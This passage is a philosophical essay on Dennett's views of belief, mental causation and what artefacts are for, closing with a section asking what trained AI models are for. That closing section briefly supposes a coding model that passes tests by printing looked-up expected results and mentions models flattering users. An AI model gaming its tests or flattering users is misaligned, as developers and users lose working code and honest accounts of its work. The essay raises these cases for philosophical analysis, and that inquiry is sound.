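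Dennett replies in part that the Martians must treat themselves as intentional systems if they observe, make theories and communicate. The idea of belief is therefore not just an aid for creatures with a limited grasp of physics. But this reply begins with observers who already have minds, so it doesn't explain how there could be a first mind.

John Haugeland, Dennett's co-author on *Intentionality*, thought that the standards by which beliefs are right or wrong come from social life and so would require a community of minds. Dennett (1993) replies in *Back from the Drawing Board* that social standards could arise only among creatures that already tended to avoid error, and that biology can explain this tendency.

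His definition of a real pattern gives a better answer, because it requires only that a shorter description be possible. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, distinguishes how far data can be compressed, which is a mathematical fact, from which compressed description is best for an observer, which depends partly on her aims and abilities. He gives the example of the string 0110111001101110. Copying it out takes 16 bits. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state but gets ten digits wrong, so if each error adds one bit, the total is 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, so the total is 10. (He doesn't count the bits needed for the instruction to repeat.) A better description, which he doesn't list, is "01101110" repeated twice. It takes 8 bits and gets nothing wrong, and this was true before anybody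 noticed it.

It also matters which data contain the pattern. When Dennett discusses Ella, he says that the data are her beliefs and desires, not her movements. If patterns of belief appear only in data that already consist of beliefs, somebody must already have interpreted her to produce the data. The example of Mrs Gardner's telephone call avoids this problem because it begins with sounds and ends with the positions of a car, two bodies and a bottle. Ascribing beliefs is a short way to predict those positions from the sounds.

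But someone has to interpret movements in terms of beliefs, and a complicated enough interpretation could find a game of chess in random dots. Geometry Matters reports the philosopher Tyler Millhouse's proposal that the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real it is likely to be. Treating people as believers does well by this test, because much the same method of interpretation works for billions of people.

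McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, raises the opposite worry, that there are too many real patterns. He points out that any data set is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation and broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity. McAllister argues that neither compression nor prediction can identify which patterns correspond to something in the world, because how well a pattern does on either test depends on how much noise other causes add, and any limit on acceptable noise would be our choice. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are, in which case calling beliefs real patterns would give them no better standing than horoscopes.

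Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter of the book in which this essay appeared but died before he could, according to Millhouse, one of its editors, in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). He might have said that one limit isn't our choice. A pattern that does no better than chance on new cases is useless for prediction, however much noise we tolerate. Horoscopes fail that test, but the prediction that Mrs Gardner's caller will arrive with a bottle passes it. McAllister is right that successful prediction doesn't show what produced a pattern, since quite different programs can draw the same bars. This is a problem for anyone who infers from our success in predicting people that they must have sentences in their heads, but much less of one for Dennett, who never thought that beliefs had to be there.

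## Can a meaning or a purpose cause anything in a physical world?

A pattern can be real and useful for prediction without having any effects. Someone who watches a car's shadow can predict where the car will go, but the shadow doesn't affect the car's path. If beliefs are like that, we can reliably predict that a driver who thinks a bridge is closed will avoid it, but we are wrong to say that she avoids it *because* she thinks it is closed.

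Light from a road sign reaches a driver's eyes, cells in her retinas fire, activity spreads through her brain, and the muscles in her arms turn the wheel. A physiologist who could trace the whole sequence would find a sufficient physical cause for each step. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked what a mental cause could add to these physical ones.

A materialist may answer that the belief is one of those brain states, so if the state turned the wheel, the belief did. That makes the belief a cause, but it doesn't give the belief's content a causal role. Fred Dretske pointed out that when a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the glass would have broken whatever her words meant. *It Is What You Think* quotes another of his comparisons for the worry that a state's being a belief matters no more to what someone does than a brick's having been made in Hoboken matters to why it broke a window.

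Like the brick's origin, content depends on history and surroundings. The coin detector's state came to mean something new in Panama although nothing inside the detector had changed. But what a neuron does next depends on its present condition and on the chemicals and currents that reach it. Its past matters only through the traces it has left. Functions raise the same difficulty. The heart moves blood because its muscle contracts, and a history of selection adds nothing to the pressure.

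### The brain as a syntactic engine

Dennett accepts that brains can't respond to meaning directly. He calls a brain a syntactic engine, a device that responds only to the form of its inputs, such as their shape, order, timing or strength. A semantic engine would respond to what its inputs meant, which he compares to a perpetual-motion machine. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) calls it "a downright mystical doctrine" to deny that brains are syntactic engines.

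Dennett argues that people can still act on meanings because selection and learning have built brains in which form and meaning usually go together. One of his examples is an animal that needs to know when it has eaten enough. No organ detects nourishment directly, so the animal relies on a mechanism that responds to friction in the throat followed by a stretched stomach. An experimenter could fool this mechanism with sawdust, but where the animal's ancestors lived, a stretched stomach usually contained food, so the mechanism did roughly what a true detector of nourishment would have done. Learning can improve the match, for instance by linking the taste of a food to how the animal feels hours later.

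On this account, we should expect mistakes, especially when an easily detected physical sign and the thing it stands for do not occur together. A frog that snaps at pellets is making this kind of mistake. A semantic engine would not make it, because it would respond to food rather than to signs of food.

### Agents made of simpler agents

A stomach switch is easy to build, but it is harder to see how such mechanisms could combine to form someone who understands a sentence. In his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, Dennett answers with a method borrowed from programmers. They describe a task as if an intelligent agent were doing it, divide that agent into several less clever ones (Dennett calls them homunculi, or little men), and keep dividing until the remaining tasks are so simple that a machine can do them.

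The chess program that grabbed an undefended knight illustrates the method. At the top is a player who wants to win pieces. Below it, one agent lists the legal moves, another scores the position each move leads to, and a third remembers the best score so far. The scorer consists of an agent that identifies pieces, one that looks up their values and one that adds the values. The third agent only has to pick the larger of two numbers. If the scores are 5 and 3, the computer stores them as 101 and 011. The leftmost digits are 1 and 0, so the first number is larger. A few switches can make this comparison, because a high voltage on one wire and a low voltage on the other send current to a particular output. This explanation doesn't require the switches to know what a number or a knight is.

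The method repays what Dennett called the loan of intelligence, because a series of ever duller clerks comes to an end.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, denies that the parts have to be less intelligent than the whole. Scientists often ascribe the same capacity to both. A piano string, for example, vibrates partly because its molecules do. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a mathematical model of learning that describes animals as predicting what will happen, and suggested it might also apply to groups of neurons. Two decades later, other researchers used the model to simulate patterns of neural activity. Figdor thinks such equations can make prediction no more mysterious than rotation, which physicists ascribe to planets and atomic nuclei using the same mathematics.

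She is right that repeating a capacity at a lower level does no harm if we already know what the capacity is. But she accepts that finding rotation in nuclei brings us no closer to explaining what rotation is, and the materialist is likewise asking what prediction is. We may have an equation that describes how a neuron's activity rises before a reward and still not know what makes the activity *about* the reward. To explain that, we have to get down to parts that aren't about anything, which Dennett's method is at least meant to do.

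Dennett later changed his mind about where the brain's motiveless parts are. A computer's power supply gives every circuit what it needs, but Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, came to think that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and do better if they connect more effectively with others. He concluded that he had stopped dividing the mind into simpler parts "at least one step too early". Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, quote his later view that the "motiveless automata" are inside the neuron, among its proteins and microtubules.

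Gessell and De Brigard, both former students of Dennett's, argue that this is a serious problem. If scientists have to describe neurons as agents with their own aims, the series of sub-agents that begins with a person may not meet the account that neuroscientists build up from cells. That would undermine attempts to match remembering or deciding to particular kinds of neural activity. It is less troubling for materialism, since the proteins still have no aims. A neuron can also take up glucose without having any information about it, true or false, so saying that the neuron "wants" glucose may add as little as saying that natural selection "wants" something.

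### What the scientists missed in the two black boxes

Even if every part of a brain is mindless, someone could still object that the parts do all the causing and that meaning is only a convenient label for the result. Dennett replied with a fable, which he first wrote in response to a talk Kim gave at Harvard in 1990 and later included in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

Scientists find two large boxes joined by a copper wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has red, green and amber lights. Pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green one flash, with about one exception in a billion. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, almost never the same string twice. When the scientists change a single bit, the amber light nearly always comes on instead.

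Each box contains an ordinary computer with an enormous program. The scientists can trace every step from the arrival of a string to the flash of a light, and they find nothing odd. Yet they can't predict which light a new string will turn on without working through the program. They also couldn't list all the cases, since the number of possible strings has more than 3,000 digits.

Then the builders, Al and Bo, turn up. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them. When someone presses button *a*, box A selects a sentence it classifies as true, translates it into English and sends it in a standard code for letters. Button *b* does the same with a sentence it classifies as false. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own facts. It flashes red for true, green for false, and amber for anything that isn't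 a well-formed English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can compose a string that makes the red light flash ("Whales don't fly") or the green one ("New York is the capital of Spain").

Some philosophers in the fable object that red doesn't quite mean "true", because some of the facts that Al and Bo stored have turned out to be wrong. Dennett lets them amend it to something like "a fairly short English sentence that box B takes to be true". Others say that the real cause must be some very complicated feature of the strings' form. He grants that such a feature exists, but nobody can state it, whereas a child can give examples of sentences that the box takes to be true. Similarly, he says it would be very hard to state what all the sounds that people hear as an English "r" have in common physically. If Bo himself were inside the box, working the lights by hand, a feature of form would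 explain what he did too, because his brain is a syntactic engine.

The fable shows that a full account of every flash can leave out why the flashes follow a rule. It doesn't show that meaning gives the electrons an extra push, and Dennett doesn't claim that it does. Kim could accept this and still say that the physical parts do all the causing. But causal explanations often need the broader description. When a small ball falls through a hole in Sober's sorting toy, its exact diameter is enough to explain the fall, but we can also correctly say that it fell because it was small, since any other small ball would have fallen too.

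Truth is less straightforward than size because it depends on things outside the box. If whales started flying tonight, "Whales don't fly" would be false tomorrow, but box B would keep flashing red until somebody corrected its facts. So the truth of the sentence acted on the box earlier, when people who had learned about whales decided what to put in it, and not when the string arrives.

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

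Dretske built a theory on this difference in timing. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he distinguishes the triggering cause of an event, which sets it off, from its structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room cools and the boiler starts, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the electrician who wired the thermostat to the boiler. If she had wired it to the garage door, the same drop would have opened the door.

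Learning can connect a brain state to a behavior, much as an electrician connects a circuit. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Seeing the butterfly put the jay's brain into a certain state, and after the illness that state makes the bird turn away. The next monarch triggers the turn, but the state is connected to turning away rather than pecking because it occurred when something poisonous was in front of the bird. So what the state indicated about the world helps explain what it does now. If the jay later avoids a harmless butterfly with similar markings, we can call that a mistake, because the state acquired its function by indicating something poisonous.

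Dretske's theory also helps with a familiar problem for theories that define a thought's content by its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example that a blow to the head might produce the thought that dogs normally produce, though nobody wants to say that the thought is then about blows. On Dretske's view, blows to the head are irrelevant to the content unless they helped give the mental state its function.

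Dennett makes the same objection to Dretske as to Ringen, that real systems follow meaning only more or less reliably, not on principle. If the jay had eaten a wholesome butterfly and then fallen ill from a virus, for example, it might have learned to avoid that kind of butterfly too. Learning responds to one event following another, which is a matter of form and timing, so the process that wires the brain is itself a syntactic engine.

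The objection is a good one against the claim that meaning guides learning infallibly, but Dretske doesn't need that claim. In the ordinary case, the jay now turns away because the butterfly was poisonous and made it ill, and this remains true even if a jay could learn the same lesson by accident.

New beliefs are harder for Dretske to explain. The driver has never before believed that this bridge is closed, so experience has had no chance to give that belief a role in controlling what she does. He would have to say that experience has shaped the abilities she uses to form it, such as reading signs and keeping track of roads, and then explain how the content of the whole belief depends on its parts. His theory is also better at explaining why a state has the effects it does than why the driver turned at that moment. Functions play a similar role in causal explanations. The fact that earlier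 hearts spread because they pumped blood doesn't move any blood today, but it helps explain why there are hearts that do.

### Swampman goes home

If a creature's history determines its mental content, a creature without a history should have no mental content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, having never met them, and couldn't mean anything by the word "house".

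The Swampman case makes the problem about causes especially clear. Swampman turns into the right street because of the state of his brain, and Davidson would have turned there because of a state exactly like it. If Davidson's state was a belief about where he lived and Swampman's isn't about anything, then having content made no difference to which way either of them turned.

One response is that present facts fix content, so Swampman has beliefs from the start. Dennett's 1971 definition suggests this, because ascribing beliefs and desires to Swampman would predict his behavior very well. The other response is that Davidson's and Swampman's movements have the same triggering causes but different explanations. Davidson's brain suits the street plan because he learned his way home, while Swampman's suits it by luck. On this view, content explains why a person's movements fit the world. This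 view goes well with Millikan's argument that the design stance is more basic than the intentional stance.

Dennett never settled comfortably on either answer. In 1993 he insisted that ascribing beliefs involves assumptions about evolution, which counts against Swampman having any. Elsewhere he refused to take the question seriously. He asked whether something atom for atom like a shark would be a shark if a cow had given birth to it, and suggested that a biologist would take this for a laboured joke. Sharks have shark parents, so we have never needed a rule for classifying one that doesn't.

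The story presents a real choice, though he has a point about how much such an impossible case can teach us. Neither answer requires a soul, but the choice affects the three materialist claims differently. If history fixes content, two people could be physically alike at this moment and still differ in what they believe, so a materialist must deny that the present state of a brain settles its owner's thoughts. She can still hold that the physical facts fix everything if she includes past ones, because the copy's origin in a lightning strike is a physical difference between it and Davidson. The most demanding claim, that we can define content in physical or functional terms, is harder to defend. A definition by history implies that Swampman doesn't think, even when he appears to be discussing the question, and a definition by present abilities needs another standard for what counts as a mistake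 on his part.

That standard might appear soon. After a week, Swampman will have met Davidson's friends, got lost in town and found his way back, and Dretske could say that some of Swampman's states have begun to acquire functions through learning.

### Rosenberg asks for the mechanism

Alex Rosenberg thinks materialists should stop trying to defend the notion of mental content. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist’s Guide to Reality* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he argues that a scientific view of the world leads to a thoroughly "disillusioned" picture of morality, the meaning of life and how well people can know themselves. He holds that physics has had no place for purposes since the seventeenth century, and that natural selection doesn't put them back. In his view, selection filters out what works badly, and it explains why organisms seem to have purposes when they have none.

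Rosenberg treats thought the same way. He thinks natural selection is the only physical process that could give a brain state its content, and it can't distinguish a frog's state that means "fly" from one that means "fly or pellet". Most philosophers regard this as an objection to explaining content by selection, but Rosenberg accepts the result and concludes that the brain states of frogs and people have no definite content at all.

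The first part of his argument depends on how he describes the filter. If animals die because their hearts don't pump, the survivors are alive partly because theirs do, and Sober's "selection for" requires nothing more. In the second part, he moves too quickly from "no perfectly precise content" to "no particular content". The frog's history may not determine whether the content is flies or food, but it does rule out mates and rainfall.

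Rosenberg put his challenge to Dennett directly in an exchange of letters that Tufts University's *Publications* dates to November 2020. The two agreed about physics and Darwin, but Rosenberg asked what mechanism allows natural selection to turn reasons into causes. He could see how people turn marks and noises into symbols, but not how natural selection could have produced anything similar before people existed.

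Dennett argued that a bear's reason for hibernating doesn't have to cause anything, because it is a free-floating rationale, a reason that neither the bear nor natural selection represents. Human beings do represent reasons, mainly in language. A spoken warning or a remembered rule is a physical thing, so it can have physical effects, and this is how reasons come to affect what people do.

This reply concedes too much, because the benefit of hibernating had effects long before anyone stated it. Representing a reason adds something different, since a person who hears that a hard winter is coming can store food before anyone goes hungry, and will do so even if the forecast is wrong. The reply also explains too little. The soprano's words were physical too, so the fact that speech is physical doesn't explain how the forecast's *meaning* affects the person who hears it. For that, Dennett needs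 his account of the syntactic engine, in which learning has made the listener respond to sounds of that form much as she would if she could respond to meaning itself.

He also answered the charge that thoughts have no definite content. It is very hard to compose a crossword with two complete solutions, and it would be vastly harder to find two conflicting but equally good translations of everything people have ever said. Similarly, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but some thirty letters of a message are usually enough to leave only one that yields sensible English. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds one good reading of so much material has, for practical purposes, found the only one.

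That argument is persuasive for people, who say a great deal, but much less so for the frog, which supplies hardly any text. Rosenberg could also object that a cipher has a solution only because somebody enciphered a message, and he doubts that the brain contains one. But he would then have to explain why it works so well to interpret people as if they had something to say. The fable also has eliminativists, who respond to Al and Bo by declaring that there is no such thing as content. They can still trace any string through the program, but if they also give up "true" and "false", they can explain no more than the scientists could before the builders arrived.

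## Who or what settles what an artefact is for?

In a 1990 paper on interpretation, Dennett argues that an inventor is "just another user" of her invention. She may know more about it than other people do, but her intentions don't settle its function. Dennett's fable of the two black boxes may suggest that makers do have the last word, because the scientists can't make sense of the boxes until Al and Bo explain what they built.

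Dennett took the idea from literary criticism. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had argued that it is a fallacy to treat what a poet meant as the test of what a poem means. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine: "One demands that it work." Dennett thinks it wildly implausible that a sign saying "Keep off the grass" is open to any reading we like, and he grants that if we can't make sense of Jones's shopping list, Jones can tell us what he meant. But poets and novelists sometimes forget what they meant, or sincerely defend a feeble reading of their own work, and Dennett thinks inventors can be just as confused about their inventions.

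### Working out a purpose from what works

The Antikythera mechanism is an intricate set of bronze gears from ancient Greece, which divers found in a shipwreck in 1900. It might have been a clock, or the machinery for a moving statue. Investigators calculated how fast its wheels turned and found that the rates matched the motions of the planets as ancient astronomers understood them. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly a model of the heavens, because it would have worked well as one.

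The same reasoning can count against a proposed function. The French architect Viollet-le-Duc thought medieval builders used a device called a cerce as movable staging to build cathedral vaults. A later historian, John Fitchen, objected that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template, and worked out a better way the builders could have held up the stones.

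These examples don't yet show that inventors lack authority over what their inventions are for. Someone who thinks the maker's intention settles a thing's function can accept both arguments, since skilled makers usually produce things that work as they intended. If the mechanism would have modelled the heavens well, that is good evidence that somebody meant it to. The argument also relies on what the mechanism's makers knew, because it compares the gears with the astronomy of their time.

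Old things with new uses make a better case for Dennett. When users find a better use for something, he says, the inventor's intentions are "of mere historical interest". Before electric irons, people pressed clothes with a solid lump of metal heated on a stove. People now buy these old irons as doorstops and bookends, and compared with the alternatives, they are better at those jobs than at ironing. An obsolete mainframe computer can make a good anchor for a boat's mooring. Someone who sets out to invent a new kind of alarm clock may produce something that is at best a paperweight. Even if Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who helped to invent the computer, had disowned word processing, computers would still be very good at it.

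Dennett doesn't think users settle what an artefact is for, either. They can misjudge what a thing is good for, and its usefulness can change over time. León and Lawler (2019), in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, extend Dennett's view of belief to artefacts. On their reading, users guess at a function, and the object and its circumstances determine whether the guess is good. Since one object can be good for several purposes, there needn't be a single right answer to what it is for.

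But "What is it for?" can mean "What will it do well now?" or "Why is it built as it is?" An old iron has a smooth, flat base because it was made to press clothes, not to hold a door open, where such a base may even make it slide. The maker's intention is therefore of more than historical interest to anyone who wants to know why the iron has that shape, and this question can have a definite answer even if the iron now has a dozen uses.

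### From function to meaning

If an iron is for pressing clothes because its maker intended it to be, Dennett asks what makes it true that she intended this. Even a sentence written in her brain in some inner language would need interpreting, so he concludes that her intention can't be what ultimately settles the iron's function. If no deeper fact settles what a thing is for, he says, none can settle "its twin: What does it mean?"

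One of Dennett's examples seems to count against this. A man, Paul, writes "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before he falls into a coma. Scientists who can decipher his brain discover that he was writing French and the note means "Large legacy—sixteen bears!" Paul had expected a fortune from his rich uncle, who left him sixteen dancing bears. Dennett accepts that in a case like this, we can learn what Paul meant from what the scientists find in his head.

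Dennett was once umpiring at first base in a baseball game when, on a close play, he jerked up his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He decided to go with the shout because he had more practice at speaking than at giving hand signals, but anyone else could have reached the same decision by the same reasoning. A brain scan might not have settled the question, because it might have found both intentions.

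The umpire's call makes it plausible that there is sometimes no fact about what a person meant, but it doesn't show that this is as common with thoughts as with tools. By Dennett's own comparison with a crossword, a person supplies too many clues for two very different solutions to be likely, whereas someone interpreting an iron has little more to go on than its weight, shape and handle. An iron can also be good for both pressing clothes and holding doors, but a runner can't be both out and safe. Because functions can coexist in a way that rival meanings can't, the two questions are less alike than "twin" suggests.

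### Teapot or watering can?

The philosophers Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen criticised Dennett's account in 2008. Vermaas and colleagues report that the two thought it failed both as a description of how people work out what artefacts are for and as advice about how to do so. Their evidence against the description came from psychologists who had asked people about objects made for one purpose and used for another.

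Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, describe three experiments of this kind with adults, six-year-olds and four-year-olds. In one story, somebody made an object for brewing tea, but people were now using it to water flowers. The participants had to say whether it was a teapot or a watering can. Adults and six-year-olds relied on the original function, as adults had in an earlier study by another researcher. The four-year-olds' answers depended partly on which function the story mentioned first. Adults and six-year-olds talked about the object's origin when explaining their answers, but four-year-olds almost never did.

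Psychologists disagree about when children begin to care what an object was designed for. Some put the change at about four or earlier, and others at around six (Defeyter, Avons and German 2007). Some in the second group think that younger children go by any goal they see someone pursue with an object, provided that its mechanism doesn't favour one use over another (Defeyter, Hearing and German 2009). If they are right, children at first give the inventor's purpose no more weight than any other user's.

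The teapot question, though, is about what kind of thing the object is, so it doesn't quite test Dennett's claim. He could agree that it is still a teapot but say that it is now for watering flowers. An experiment Deborah Kelemen published in 1999 comes closer, because she asked what the object was for. In her story, as León and Lawler describe it, a man's washing machine has shrunk all his clothes, so he builds a device to stretch them. He then gives it to a friend, who regularly uses it to exercise and stretch his back. Most participants said the device was for stretching clothes.

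Other experiments fit Dennett's view better. In a study by Sergio Chaigneau, also described by León and Lawler, an inventor tries to make a mop by fixing strips of nylon to a long wooden pole. Nylon soaks up water poorly, and participants wouldn't call the result a mop, despite the inventor's intention. Deborah Siegel and Maureen Callanan varied how many people in a story adopted a new use for an object. When many did, participants favoured the new use over the original one. The friend with the bad back was only one person, which may be why his use didn't change what the device was for.

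Shape matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes experiments by Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson in which people said a chair-shaped object was a chair, even though someone had made it as a plant stand. People wouldn't call an object a chair if its shape was odd enough, even when its maker meant it for sitting on.

Vaesen and van Amerongen argue that they don't have to decide which group of psychologists is right, because even those who stress shape and use count the designer's intention as one consideration. This is enough to refute the claim that people judge artefacts only by what they do best. Some psychologists, including Defeyter and German (2003), even use Dennett's term "design stance" for the habit he argues against, which is making sense of an object's features in terms of its designer's purpose.

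León and Lawler reply that Dennett never set out to describe everything people do. When Fodor objected that people often predict one another by rules of thumb rather than by working out what would be rational, Dennett answered that he was interested in everyday psychology at its best, the part worth building into science. León and Lawler think he could likewise keep our useful habits with artefacts and discard the rest.

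This protects Dennett from the experiments, but he then has to show that attention to the designer belongs to the part we can discard. Sometimes it does, as when we want to predict what the friend will do with the stretching device tomorrow and should ask about his back. But if the device has clips just the right size for a shirt cuff, we need the shrunken clothes, rather than the friend's exercises, to explain them.

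### The Babylonian battery

Some ancient vessels, which León and Lawler date to the second century BC, are a test case for Dennett's account as advice on interpreting artefacts. They contain iron and copper, and two different metals in an acidic liquid such as vinegar make a simple battery. Someone who asked only what the vessels could do well might conclude that the Babylonians had electricity. León and Lawler report that researchers generally agree the Babylonians didn't use the vessels as batteries. Some of the proposed electrical uses required parts that nobody has found, and for others, chemical analysis showed that the necessary reaction hadn't taken place.

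On a rival account, which Vermaas and colleagues take from Vaesen and van Amerongen, the vessels held sacred scrolls, and their makers used iron and copper because they believed these metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. To reach this explanation, an archaeologist has to consider both what the vessels can do and what the Babylonians believed.

Dennett has a good reply to the first half of this story. A battery with nothing to power isn't good for much, so the electrical theory fails for the same reason as the theory that something hopeless at pitting cherries was for pitting them. Dennett recognised that what works well depends on the circumstances. León and Lawler recall his example of Martians who find an 8088 chip, a complete computer, inside a typewriter with an electronic screen. The Martians expect far too much of the typewriter because they don't know that installing a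 mass-produced computer was cheaper for the manufacturer than designing a chip that did only what a typewriter needs.

The scrolls are a harder problem for Dennett. Iron and copper don't protect anything from divine terror, so nobody could discover this purpose by studying what the vessels do well, and it makes sense only given a false belief.

León and Lawler suggest that Dennett can appeal to a hypothetical designer. Some literary critics ask what an imagined author would have meant by a text, without claiming that the actual author meant it. An engineer who takes apart a rival's product can likewise ask what an imagined designer would have intended. This works well for another of Vaesen and van Amerongen's examples, a DVD player. They argue that a new owner who finds the play button by its triangle or label is treating the designer as a rational person who was trying to tell her something.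 But she can find the button just as easily by imagining a sensible designer, without knowing whether a real one chose the triangle.

The imagined designer of the Babylonian vessels would have to fear divine terror and trust in iron and copper. The only reason to give her those beliefs is that the actual makers had them, so she is modelled on the makers and is not an alternative to them. León and Lawler think Dennett might say that the vessels were batteries in some sense, although the people who kept scrolls in them never knew it. They add that this may be a weakness in his theory, because it can yield functions far from anything anyone ever did with the object.

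### One iron, three accounts

An iron that a foundry cast for pressing clothes might now hold open a kitchen door. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what such a thing is for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them by how much they rely on people's intentions.

If the maker's intention settles the matter, the iron is still for pressing clothes. The psychologist Paul Bloom takes a similar view of how we classify things. He says that even if people used every flatiron in existence as a doorstop, we wouldn't want to class them as doorstops. The maker's-intention account also easily explains how an artefact can fail. If the first iron anyone made was useless, it was still for pressing clothes, which is why we can say it failed.

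The account becomes more complicated if choosing an object counts as much as making it. Neander, who explains biological functions by natural selection, thinks that an artefact gets its function when someone selects it in the belief or hope that it will have a certain effect. That person may be designing a new hammer or driving in a nail with the heel of her shoe. On this view, the iron gained a second function when somebody chose it to hold the door open. We then need a further argument to show that its proper function is pressing clothes and not holding doors.

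If present use determines an artefact's function, an iron used as a doorstop is a doorstop. This is the easiest account to apply to things that nobody designed. People who walk the same way from a kitchen to a vegetable garden every day wear a path, and it serves them just as well as one laid out on purpose. But an iron in a box in the attic would have no function. Present use is also a poor standard for judging malfunction. If someone hammers a nail with the iron and its handle snaps, the iron hasn't malfunctioned, because it was never supposed to be a hammer.

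Millikan bases an artefact's function on its history of reproduction, as she does a heart's. Foundries made more irons because earlier ones had pressed clothes, so the iron by the door is for pressing clothes. If a foundry later began casting copies because the old irons sold well as doorstops, the copies would eventually be for holding doors open. This account explains why irons exist and why they have flat bases.

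A theory that derives an artefact's function from its ancestors has trouble with the first iron, which had none. Millikan answers with the example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The new shade is for camouflage, because it comes from a mechanism that natural selection favoured for matching chameleons to their surroundings. She thinks that human intentions likewise have the function of bringing about what we intend. A device that someone makes to press clothes gets its function from that intention, even if it doesn't work.

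Fertility charms are harder for the historical account to explain. People have copied them for generations, but not because earlier ones made anybody fertile. On the usual version of the account, a function has to be something that earlier examples successfully did, so ensuring fertility can't be what the charms are for. The Babylonian metals would raise the same problem if they were there to ward off divine terror. A defender might say that the charms spread because they comforted people, so comfort is their function, but they comforted people only because people thought they were for something else.

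Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine parts of all three accounts. On their view, a function comes from a plan for using the object. For the iron, the plan is to heat it on a stove and press it against cloth. The designer must have good reason to think the plan will work (here, that heavy metal holds heat) and must pass the plan on to users. Anyone can make up a plan for using an iron as a doorstop, but that isn't the plan that came with the iron. The account fits how we learn to use most things, though it leaves the fertility charm without a function unless a mistaken reason for expecting it to work is good enough.

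### Does a materialist need to leave minds out?

Each of these accounts has to mention minds to explain what the iron is for. Makers and users have minds, and foundries copied irons because customers wanted smooth shirts.

Crawford Elder and Beth Preston both try to make intentions less important. Elder argues that an artisan who copies an object continues a history that began long before he started work, a history that "shapes his shaping" and owes little or nothing to his will. Preston points out that people can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that has plates and potted plants. She thinks the same social process produces such purposes and the artefacts that serve them, so it makes no sense to ask which came first. Elder and Preston are right that a maker's intentions have causes outside her head, but those intentions can still have effects. If customers had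 stopped caring about creases, the foundries would have stopped casting irons.

The fertility charm suggests that an account of what artefacts are for can't leave out minds altogether. People can go on copying a thing for an effect it has never had, because they wrongly believe it works, but natural selection can't favour an organ for an effect that no such organ has ever had. This difference counts against Dennett's claim that interpreting artefacts and interpreting organisms are a single project. Both involve asking what a thing would be good for, but only artefacts sometimes require us to ask what somebody wrongly thought they would be good for.

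Van Amerongen (2008) says in *The interpretation of artifacts* that most science-minded philosophers have neglected artefacts because things that depend on minds seemed to them unscientific or trivial. She counts Dennett as an important exception. A materialist can accept that some things depend on minds. If the physical facts can fix whether a painting has sold at auction, they can also fix what an iron is for. A materialist needs functions that no mind supplied only to explain how minds arose, and that explanation doesn't involve irons.

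Some things have a maker and a purpose but perhaps no intention behind them. A spider makes its web, and the web is for catching insects, but we may hesitate to say that the spider intends anything, since it spins by instinct. The web still has a function because, over generations, spiders whose webs caught more insects left more young.

People and natural selection can also shape the same thing. The anthropologist Dan Sperber gives the example of seedless grapes, which growers breed for eating. Without seeds, the fruit seems to have lost its biological function and become purely an artefact. Sperber argues that, like wild grapes, it still attracts animals that spread the vine, but the animals are now humans, who do so by taking cuttings.

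## What are trained AI systems for, and do they have aims of their own?

Growers produced the seedless grape by choosing among vines, without designing its cells, and engineers produce AI systems in a somewhat similar way. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, predicts how a text will continue, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers first train it on existing text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), and its score depends on the probability it gave the word that actually comes next. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers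 more probable. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or another model that predicts how people would rate the answer. After enough adjustments, the model can do things that nobody wrote instructions for, and its engineers often can't explain how it does them.

Suppose a company trains a model in this way to write software, and someone asks what the model is for. One answer is whatever the developer says it is for. OpenAI, for example, describes how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Another answer is whatever the score rewarded, which might be code that passes automatic tests. A third is whatever the user wants from it, and a teacher might use the model only to write quiz questions. A fourth is whatever the model does, which may include things nobody asked for, such as flattering users.

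These answers set different standards for failure. If the model learns to pass the tests by looking up the expected results and printing them, it succeeds perfectly by the score's standard but fails by the developer's, and the teacher may never notice. What the model actually does sets no standard, for the same reason that Cummins's causal roles didn't. The dispute over whether makers or users settle what an iron is for therefore also arises for models. But a foundry shapes an iron directly, whereas a developer shapes a model largely through the score, so a purpose that the score doesn't reflect may have little effect on the model.

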